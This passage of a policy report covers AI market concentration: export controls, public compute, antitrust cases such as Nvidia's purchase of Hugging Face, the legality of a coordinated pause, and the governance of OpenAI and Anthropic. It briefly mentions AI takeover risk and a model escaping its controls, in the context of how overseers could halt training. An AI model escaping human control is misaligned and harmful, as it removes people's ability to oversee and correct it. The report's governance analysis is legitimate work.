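American developers and cloud companies gain when their foreign rivals can't buy chips. Under the November rule, a company headquartered in the United States can take advanced chips to Malaysia or Brazil without the new licence if its supplier files certain reports, while a local competitor has to wait for a licence. The Diffusion Rule also gave large American and allied cloud companies a way around the quotas that few others could have used. Anthropic supports the three bills in the defence package, all of which would hold back the Chinese developers it competes with.

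But these rules also cost some very large firms a great deal. The Diffusion Rule would have limited where Amazon, Google and Microsoft could build data centers. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and in 2025 it led a successful lobbying campaign against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying its chips. The exemption for American companies may also have a security purpose, since US officials can prosecute an American company more easily than a foreign firm that resells its chips.

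The objection is therefore right about competition between countries but much weaker about competition within the United States. Chip controls probably reduce the number of developers at the world's frontier by keeping Chinese firms behind it. They don't determine whether OpenAI or a startup gets Nvidia's next shipment, which still depends mostly on who can pay.

### Could governments share compute out?

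Sastry and colleagues proposed three uses of compute, one of which was allocation. A government with the power to deny chips to some buyers could also decide who should receive them.

The January rule already protects American orders from Chinese demand, and the Gain AI Act would have gone further, but neither reserves chips for small buyers. A licence for very large clusters could require the operator to set aside, say, 5 per cent of its capacity, at cost, for universities and new companies. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would be 5,000 chips, which could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days but would take 579 days to reach 10²⁶. The set-aside would support serious research and independent safety testing, but it would not create a new frontier developer. Publicly funded computers face the same problem of scale.

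A cap on training compute would affect the number of firms at the frontier more. If nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with a million chips could build nothing larger than a developer with 100,000 chips and a month to train. More firms could reach the frontier because the law would stop it from moving. The leaders would then compete on algorithms, which are easier to hide than data centres and, according to Barnett, make the cap less effective over time.

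Wider access also makes monitoring harder if it means more owners. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and have them rent from large cloud companies instead. Many people could then use the chips, but the chips would stay in a few buildings, where they are easier to inspect. The plan would also send cloud companies their smaller competitors as customers, when five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. Unless the law also required the cloud companies to serve those customers on fair terms, the plan would give them more power.

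## Competition law and public computing power

Competition law and publicly funded computers are the two tools that could most directly change how many organisations compete in AI. Competition law limits what a powerful company may buy and whom it may shut out. Requiring cloud companies to serve smaller competitors on fair terms would be a familiar kind of remedy to competition lawyers. Public computing gives researchers and small firms some of the machines they can't afford.

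### What an authority has to prove

Competition law allows a company to be large or to have no serious rival. In the United States, a firm may charge a monopoly price if it won its position with a better product. What more an authority has to prove depends on the kind of case.

Merger cases depend on predictions about how a deal will affect competition. In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, and the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to persuade a judge of this to block a deal. The European Commission can prohibit a merger without first going to court, and the companies then have to ask a court to reverse the decision.

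In a conduct case, the authority challenges what a firm has already done. Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, it must define a market and show that the firm has monopoly power there and gained or kept that power by excluding rivals. European law has a similar rule for "dominant" firms. The OECD counted eight developers on its price frontier, so no model developer is an obvious monopolist, though Nvidia is much closer to being one.

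Newer laws on digital markets in the EU and the UK let regulators place duties on very large platforms in advance, without proving harm each time. Von Thun, Radsch and Nie, in *AI and Market Concentration*, a brief from the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, recommend using all of these laws. They also want authorities to break up monopolies, make AI models work with one another, and regulate cloud computing as a public utility.

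Competition law addresses market power, so a competition authority would have no grounds to stop a training run that is dangerous but does not lessen competition.

### Nvidia and the library of open models

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million open-weight models. Its users include 18 million developers and over 200,000 companies, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face* reports that about $11.9 billion of the price would go to Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion to employees who join Nvidia.

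Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models, so the purchase would not remove a direct competitor. To block it, an authority would have to show that Nvidia could use one business to harm rivals in the other, and that it would profit from doing so.

Suppose Nvidia bought Hugging Face and had it make new models run well on Nvidia's chips a few months before other companies' chips. Some users might leave, reducing Hugging Face's profit by $100 million a year. But if the delay led developers to buy $500 million more of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia kept 60 cents of each dollar, Nvidia would gain $300 million. An independent Hugging Face would have no reason to delay support for other chips, because it would lose users without profiting from Nvidia's chip sales. The government would need real figures in place of these invented ones.

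The Justice Department has started asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and how Nvidia might use the platform against rivals, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. In a wider investigation that began under President Biden, officials have also explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. Few customers could refuse such an offer when chips are scarce. The report relies on two unnamed people, and the department has not accused Nvidia of breaking the law.

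Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips and that nobody will need Nvidia's to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. The promise also looked less secure when Huang resigned in November. *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (Pragya, 2026) describes the doubts this raised about the company's commitment to open models. Nvidia later reinstated him, but a legally binding merger condition would have applied no matter who ran the company. An authority could, for example, require Hugging Face to give rival chipmakers the same technical information as Nvidia on the same day, and appoint a monitor to check that it does.

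The US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. But in 2024 American and European authorities let Nvidia buy Run:ai, which makes software that helps AI chips run more efficiently. The US Justice Department has since looked at that deal again. Several countries have opened inquiries into Nvidia's business practices, but Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, found that these efforts had largely stalled. By then, Britain's competition authority had identified over 90 partnerships and investments involving Nvidia and five other large technology companies but had not formally acted.

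The US administration has not been keen to block mergers. It removed the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Gail Slater, in February 2026, and merger investigations were close to a record low in 2025 (Hoffman 2026, *After DOJ antitrust firing, Trump's Washington is wide open for mergers*). A report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee counted 30 mergers worth over $10 billion in 2025, significantly more than in any of the previous three years (MacFarlane 2026, *Paving the way for job losses*). President Trump has also disclosed owning Nvidia stock, though NDTV reports no indication that he is involved in the investigation. If the Justice Department does not act, state attorneys general could still sue, and the European Commission might review the deal if it has jurisdiction.

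Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The purchase would probably not directly change the number of frontier developers. It matters more to the developers just behind them, many of whom publish open-weight models and need a neutral place to distribute those models.

### The cutoff that OpenAI called off

Cursor is a coding assistant that sends programmers' requests to models from several developers. SpaceX, which makes its own Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026, two months after agreeing to it. Companies must notify the US authorities before a purchase of that size, so the quick closing suggests that the authorities saw no need for a long investigation.

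Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output in violation of its terms.

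That is a real commercial risk, since Cursor handles much of that output. But OpenAI also sells its own coding assistant, so the cutoff would have hurt a competitor as well as protecting OpenAI's technology.

Competition law could have done little for Cursor. American companies are mostly free to choose their customers, and the exceptions apply to monopolists. OpenAI served about 5 per cent of Cursor's customers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. European law can require a dominant firm to supply something its rivals can't do without, but OpenAI's models hardly met that test. The EU's rules on changing cloud providers wouldn't have helped either, because they protect a customer who leaves a supplier and here the supplier was leaving, as Constantin (2026) points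 out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, and cut off OpenAI's access two months later. AI Central's *Access Revoked* notes that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. A startup can therefore lose access to a model because of who buys it. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will determine whether entrepreneurs or oligopolists shape the next applications.

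OpenAI kept supplying Cursor past the November deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. Its GPT-6 models, including Astra, will be available in Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. According to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), the deal has stronger protections for the models and their output, but neither company disclosed the financial terms.

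OpenAI hasn't explained the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may want more revenue before it sells shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent data centres.

These companies need one another. SpaceX sells a product that works better with its rivals' models, and at least one of those rivals rents SpaceX's computers. Each could hurt the others by withdrawing, which gives all of them a reason to settle, but a startup with no data centres cannot make that threat.

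A law could protect startups by requiring model developers to treat similar customers alike and to give notice, perhaps six months, before ending a customer's access. It would need a safety exception so that a developer could immediately cut off a customer using its model for cyberattacks. Companies would soon test that exception, since OpenAI cited its responsibility for Astra when it withheld the model from Cursor, so someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the danger was real.

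### Investors who are also landlords

Cloud companies can influence developers without cutting off their access to computing power. In January 2025 FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received financial stakes, some consultation rights and some exclusivity. The developers had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, leave other companies short of chips and skilled people, and give the investors sensitive information. They did not conclude that any of the partnerships was illegal.

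Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, treats the FTC's report as a guide to bringing cases. He wants authorities to make cloud companies unwind their stakes in AI developers, because the stakes bind developers to firms they might otherwise displace. He also thinks the stakes inflate the cloud companies' profits. A cloud company invests in a developer, which pays money back for computing, and the cloud company records the payment as revenue. If the developer's value rises, the cloud company can also record the gain as profit. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

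However, selling the shares would not by itself end a developer's promise to use one company's cloud. Exclusivity terms and spending commitments probably affect the developer's independence more than the shareholding does, and an authority could challenge them without forcing a sale.

The US case against Google's search monopoly now also covers AI. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had protected its monopoly illegally, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive deals for distributing its search engine and its Gemini app, so that Google could not repeat the strategy with chatbots. Google must also share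 some search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. In December he limited default agreements to one year at a time. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government filed its own appeal in February.

Wheeler and Baer (2025), in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era*, call for forward-looking competition policy. The government sued Google in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and got its remedies almost five years later. If the compute used for frontier models grows fourfold a year, as Korinek reported, it grows about a thousandfold in five years. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, argue that after-the-fact enforcement is too slow for such fast-moving markets.

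### If the boom ends badly

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust would let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He compares the AI boom to the railroads. After the financial panic of 1893, many American railroads went bankrupt, and J. P. Morgan and other bankers combined them into a few large systems.

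Merger law makes it more likely that a cloud provider could take over an AI developer. Courts may allow an otherwise illegal purchase if the company for sale is about to fail, can't reorganise in bankruptcy, and has no offer from a buyer that raises fewer competition concerns. For example, a developer might run out of money while owing its cloud provider $20 billion. In a market crash, the provider might be the only bidder with enough cash. A judge would then have to choose between allowing the takeover and letting the developer close.

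Wheeler therefore wants regulators to act beforehand. They could, for instance, limit the stakes and exclusive contracts that make a cloud provider the natural buyer. Sharma's plan to unwind the stakes would also reduce the chance that one failure brings down several companies. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, another Open Markets Institute report, Scherer argues that governments should not rescue AI companies that overspent.

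A bust could also help newcomers. Bankrupt companies sell their equipment cheaply, as telephone companies did with fibre-optic cable after the crash of 2000, and a university or a startup might buy a data centre for a fraction of its cost. But cable lasts for decades, while AI chips age in a few years, so buyers would have to move quickly.

### Agents that are hard to leave

Max von Thun is more worried about what happens if the boom continues. People can easily switch chatbots. A personal AI agent, which can shop, send email and make bookings, learns its user's preferences and connects to the user's bank, calendar and social media accounts. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun argues that people will find such an agent much harder to leave. The company that owns it could then charge sellers high commissions or steer users towards purchases that benefit the company.

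The largest companies also start with an advantage because they can bundle agents with products people already use. Google puts Gemini in its search engine and in Android phones, and Meta puts its Muse agent in WhatsApp and Instagram. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes an earlier version of this pattern, in which companies benefited from the open internet and then built closed services on it.

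Von Thun proposes four remedies. Competition authorities would stop big companies from favouring their own agents, and agents would have to work with other services so that people could switch. Governments would also ban invasive surveillance and require an agent to act in its user's interest rather than its owner's.

The switching rule resembles the one that lets people keep their phone number when they change networks. A user might download the agent's memory of their preferences and load it into a competing agent. Permissions are harder to move, because a bank has good reason to check any new agent before giving it access to an account, and a company could use security as an excuse to keep rivals out. Von Thun admits that the market is still competitive, so his case depends on a forecast. But his remedies would cost much less now than after hundreds of millions of people had settled on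 one agent.

These measures would affect the frontier only indirectly. A company that controls the most popular agent can spend the revenue on training, so keeping that market open would slightly narrow its funding lead over competitors.

### Computers that the public pays for

Governments can also give people computing power directly. The EU has the largest plan of the three considered here. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips each. It first proposed four and later as many as five. Companies and other groups had submitted 76 expressions of interest by June. EU governments approved the legal basis in January 2026, with the formal selection of sites still to come. Private investors would pay most of the cost.

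The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on computers that belong to government laboratories and companies. A federal task force recommended in 2023 that Congress spend $2.6 billion on it over six years. The National Science Foundation instead started a pilot in January 2024, with help from other agencies and 25 outside partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 the foundation offered up to $35 million for a centre to run the resource long term.

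California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. A consortium would design it and report to the legislature by January 2027. However, the provision takes effect only if lawmakers fund it, and SB 53 provides no funding.

For comparison, Elon Musk's xAI says the Colossus cluster it built in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025.

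| Cluster or programme | Money | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion fund for four or five sites | About 100,000 at each |
| NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years, as recommended | No target; 65,000 if every $40,000 bought one |
| CalCompute | None in SB 53 | No target |
| Colossus | Private | About 200,000 in early 2025 |

A gigafactory would have half as many chips as Colossus had then, though they would be newer. If each chip were two and a half times as fast as an H100, the site would have the computing power of 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Five sites would have a little over 70 per cent of that amount, but OpenAI's computing power is growing too. NAIRR's recommended budget is $433 million a year, about what OpenAI plans to spend on compute every three days in 2026.

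How public computers are shared matters as much as how many there are. One team using a whole gigafactory could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, but if a hundred projects shared it equally, each would need more than three years. Public computers usually serve many users because taxpayers expect fair access, which rules out training a frontier model. A government that wants a new frontier developer would have to give most of a machine to one team, pay for its failed experiments, and justify the decision to the teams it turned down.

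Smaller allocations are still useful because they let academics test safety methods, study open-weight models and check companies' claims without asking a developer for free access. NAIRR's reliance on donations from developers weakens that independence, since a company may stop giving to people who embarrass it. Most of the public money would also go on Nvidia's chips, so a programme that spread access to computing could strengthen the most concentrated part of the supply chain.

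The owner of a public computer can stop a training run by shutting down the job. For a gigafactory, governments and private investors would have to specify in their contract who gives that order.

### Would more competitors make anyone safer?

People who want to break up AI companies and people who want to slow them down often say they oppose concentrated power, but the two groups disagree about what effect another frontier developer would have.

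The case for having more developers is that they can check one another. If five companies have similar models, a government can buy from any of them, and none has an exclusive system it could use to overpower the rest. Employees who object to one company's safety policy can work for another. A single developer would be easier to regulate, but a president or a chief executive could also take control of it more easily.

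The case against starts from Cotra's worry that a close rival leaves a company less time to be careful. A developer with a one-year lead can spend three months testing a model and still be first, while one with a one-month lead cannot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which teams compete to finish a powerful AI and can go faster by cutting safety. In this model, adding teams can make disaster more likely, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The model assumes that the first team to finish gains an enormous advantage, so it fits a fast feedback loop like the one Cotra describes better than it fits ordinary competition for customers.

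More developers also make a slowdown harder to agree on. Suppose each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement. The chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with two developers, but only 43 per cent with eight. Companies watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, but a single defector can still lead the others to give up. In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model while Google released four.

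Both arguments are partly right, and much of competition policy is compatible with both. Protecting coding startups from sudden cutoffs, or letting people switch agents, reduces market power without adding frontier developers. Giving researchers public computers for safety tests does the same. Cheaper chips and a publicly funded frontier developer, however, would let more companies train the most dangerous models. These measures make more sense if a regulator can already stop a training run.

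### When rivals agree to slow down

The frontier developers could also agree to a pause, but competition law might then treat them as a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to limit what they sell, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They look more closely at the effects of agreements on technical standards, and allow many of them.

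Whether a slowdown breaks competition law depends on how it comes about. Anthropic may delay a model on its own, and OpenAI may do the same in response, because neither has promised the other anything. The companies can probably agree on a common safety test if each decides alone what to do with the results. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed that none of them would release a better model before March, customers could sue for three times their losses.

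Good intentions are a weak defence in US competition law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. An AI pause would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged conspiracy delayed technology that would have helped it. But an AI pause would also be an agreement between rivals to develop something more slowly.

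The White House accord probably gives its signatories little protection from antitrust liability. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' informal approval did not excuse oil companies that had fixed prices. President Trump signed the accord, but it is voluntary, and his signature would not clearly protect the other signatories if their shared standards came to limit releases.

The simplest way to avoid antitrust risk when AI developers pause together is a law that requires the pause, because companies that obey a law haven't conspired. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four ways to make developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, all hire the same auditor, or follow a legal requirement. The agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk and the legal requirement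 the least. The US Constitution also protects companies that lobby together for such a law.

Congress could instead exempt safety agreements, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. A weaker option is a letter in which the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, which doesn't stop customers from suing.

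An exemption from competition law could give incumbents a lawful way to agree on limits that newcomers can't meet, which is what critics of AI regulation fear most. The exemption would need to cover only stated dangers, expire unless officials renewed it, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Newcomers would need a right to join on equal terms, and someone from outside the industry would have to attend the meetings.

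## Company charters and public ownership: the OpenAI restructuring

The board of any frontier developer can order the company to pause on its own, whereas competitors need legal protection to pause together. Staff report to the chief executive, who reports to the board, so the directors can stop internal use of a model or a training run that no regulator knows about. Ownership matters because it usually determines who appoints those directors.

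Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk. OpenAI and Anthropic instead let bodies that don't exist to make a profit choose most of their directors.

OpenAI's history suggests that legal authority alone may not let a board enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the board of its nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The directors had full authority to do so and no duty to make money for investors. Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and the company's staff, who held valuable shares. Two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A board that halted an expensive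 training run could face pressure from the same groups, which now have far more money at stake.

### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later added a for-profit business to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed separating the two. The nonprofit would have become a philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the plan.

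State officials could intervene because a charity controlled the company. Nobody owns a charity, and members of the public usually can't sue over how it uses its assets, so state attorneys general sue on their behalf. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held by any nonprofit that does business in the state, wherever it is incorporated.

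Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the terms. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the new company, and Microsoft held 27 per cent.

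### What the foundation can do

The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, so it would keep control even if its 26 per cent stake shrank. According to a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and let it remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create other shares that can vote on directors. In decisions about safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests.

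The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see everything its directors see. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow a model's release.

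It is less clear whether the committee could halt training. The phrase "up to and including" suggests that stopping a release is the furthest it can go. But the committee also has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, including how it develops models. The committee could rely on that wording if it wanted to stop a dangerous training run. If executives resisted, the foundation's board could replace the company's directors with people who would give the order.

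However, many of the same people may sit on both boards. A year after the restructuring, only two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be people who did not also serve on the company's board. To overrule the company, directors on both boards would have to overrule their own decisions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

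### Notice, meetings and a court in San Francisco

The memorandum is a contract, so California can enforce it in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent. The foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material cut in the foundation's special rights, such as its power to appoint directors
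- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review a proposed change. Senior executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter, and members of one foundation committee must be available twice a year. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

Notice gives Bonta less power than a veto would. If he objected to a sale, he would have 21 days to negotiate or ask a judge to block it. The memorandum sets no fines, so in court it would mainly serve as the basis for an order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises. Customers and researchers can't seek that order, so enforcement depends on whether two state officials and their successors stay interested.

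The notice terms cover OpenAI's structure more than its conduct. Bonta must receive advance notice if the foundation plans a material change to the committee's authority. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell him if a model escapes its controls, or if executives and the committee disagree about a release. He could ask about such events, since OpenAI must give his office timely information about its operations for the regular meetings.

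### Did anyone use these powers in 2026?

OpenAI had several occasions to use the committee in 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in, the delayed launch of GPT-5.6 and the September pause in training. Altman and Greg Brockman describe pauses as decisions the company makes. There appears to be no public sign that the committee ordered the delay or the pause, or that either attorney general went to court over the break-in.

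The committee may still get its way in private, and executives who know that it can block a release have a reason to hold back a doubtful model themselves. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee is working quietly or doing nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted a stop that a company had used or tested in front of outsiders, and OpenAI's doesn't seem to meet that standard. The attorneys general could ask OpenAI to publish how many times the committee has refused or delayed something.

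Paul Christiano, a member of the committee, was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces three public lectures he gave late that year. Speaking for himself and not for the foundation, he said that developers should probably slow down now. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

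Christiano's remedies include shared safety standards and international coordination, which no single company can provide. The committee can stop OpenAI but not Google, so a member who wants the whole industry to slow down might hesitate to stop one developer because its rivals could take the lead.

Investors may also put pressure on the committee's position. OpenAI could list its shares as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that if the structure lowered the share price, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. They could refuse, and this is probably where the agreement gives them the most influence.

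### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no parent charity. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust chooses its own new members. Recent ones include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Anthropic has announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve.

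The trust holds a single share that elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that the trust chose only one of five. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* But it can replace its four directors, and a board majority could then dismiss him or stop a training run. Christiano was once a trustee, so the two companies have drawn on the same small group of specialists.

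Anthropic's seven founders hold another special share through a company called Founder LLC, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders decide how to cast those votes, with one vote each. Together they own only about 10 per cent of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so their voting power is about five times their stake. Investors who bought shares in the 19 November stock market listing hold part of the remaining 49.9 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

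### Who can overrule the trust?

The listing raised $81.3 billion without giving public investors control of the board. Insiders pose a more serious threat to the trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the arrangement, according to Fortune. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of the older charter, puts the threshold for changing the trust's powers at 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock or 85 per cent of all votes. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees get votes on special matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity.

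The trust is supposed to restrain the people who run Anthropic, but on this reading they can override it if enough of their staff agree. Such agreement is plausible, since OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. There is a reasonable case for an override, because trustees who pick their own successors could otherwise drift or make a terrible mistake with nobody to correct them. It would be safer to require the agreement of someone outside the company, and OpenAI at least has to tell an attorney general first.

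The founders' special share will lapse once most of them have left. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a takeover, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Until then, the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. Its board also has a safety and risk committee, like those the White House accord promises.

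| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | The foundation's board | The trust |
| Who can order a halt | The safety committee for releases and perhaps training; the company's board | The company's board |
| Who can change the arrangement | The foundation's board, after notice to officials | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
| Which outsiders can go to court | Two attorneys general | Larger shareholders |

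Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation that neglects its public purpose. In a listed company, they must own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first-day closing price of about $97, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, so the listing made it much easier for a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner to qualify. They would still struggle to win, because judges give directors wide freedom to balance profit against purpose.

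Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. The company has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could afford a delay of a few months. It did postpone the main training of its next model less than two weeks after listing. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, even if the trustees supported it.

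### The state as shareholder

A government could try to take the place of the foundation or the trust by buying shares. In August 2025 the United States took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded or promised. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

Supporters of public stakes argue that taxpayers should share the profits of companies they help. This argument becomes stronger if AI replaces much human work, because the stakes could fund payments to people who have lost their wages. But a stake like the one in Intel gives the state little control over decisions. It also gives officials a financial reason to go easy on the company and favour it over rivals. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the Intel deal, also decides who needs an export licence.

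Buying real influence at a frontier developer would be expensive. A tenth of Anthropic was worth about $130 billion at the end of its first day of trading, roughly fifteen times what the US government paid for its Intel stake. Even that stake in Anthropic would carry about 5 per cent of the general votes and no say over the trust's four directors.

A golden share costs much less because it gives its holder a veto over listed decisions and almost no claim on profits. The US government obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters, send jobs abroad or close certain plants. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick objected, according to The Wall Street Journal.

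At an AI developer, a golden share might cover training runs above a stated capability, internal use of the resulting models, and transfers of model weights. Its holder could block a run before it began, without the need for a new regulator. The share would apply even to the company in the earlier example, which keeps its 2028 model in-house, as long as the company had to disclose its plans to the holder.

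Whoever is president would control the veto and could abuse it as easily as any other power to halt training. If an independent agency held the share instead and courts could review its decisions, the arrangement would be much like the licensing power Amodei wants. However, Congress could apply a licensing law to every developer at once.

### One national project

Nationalisation would go further and put the developers under government command. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence. A president would need authorisation from Congress to take over a company. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation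 for property it takes, which might exceed $1 trillion for Anthropic alone.

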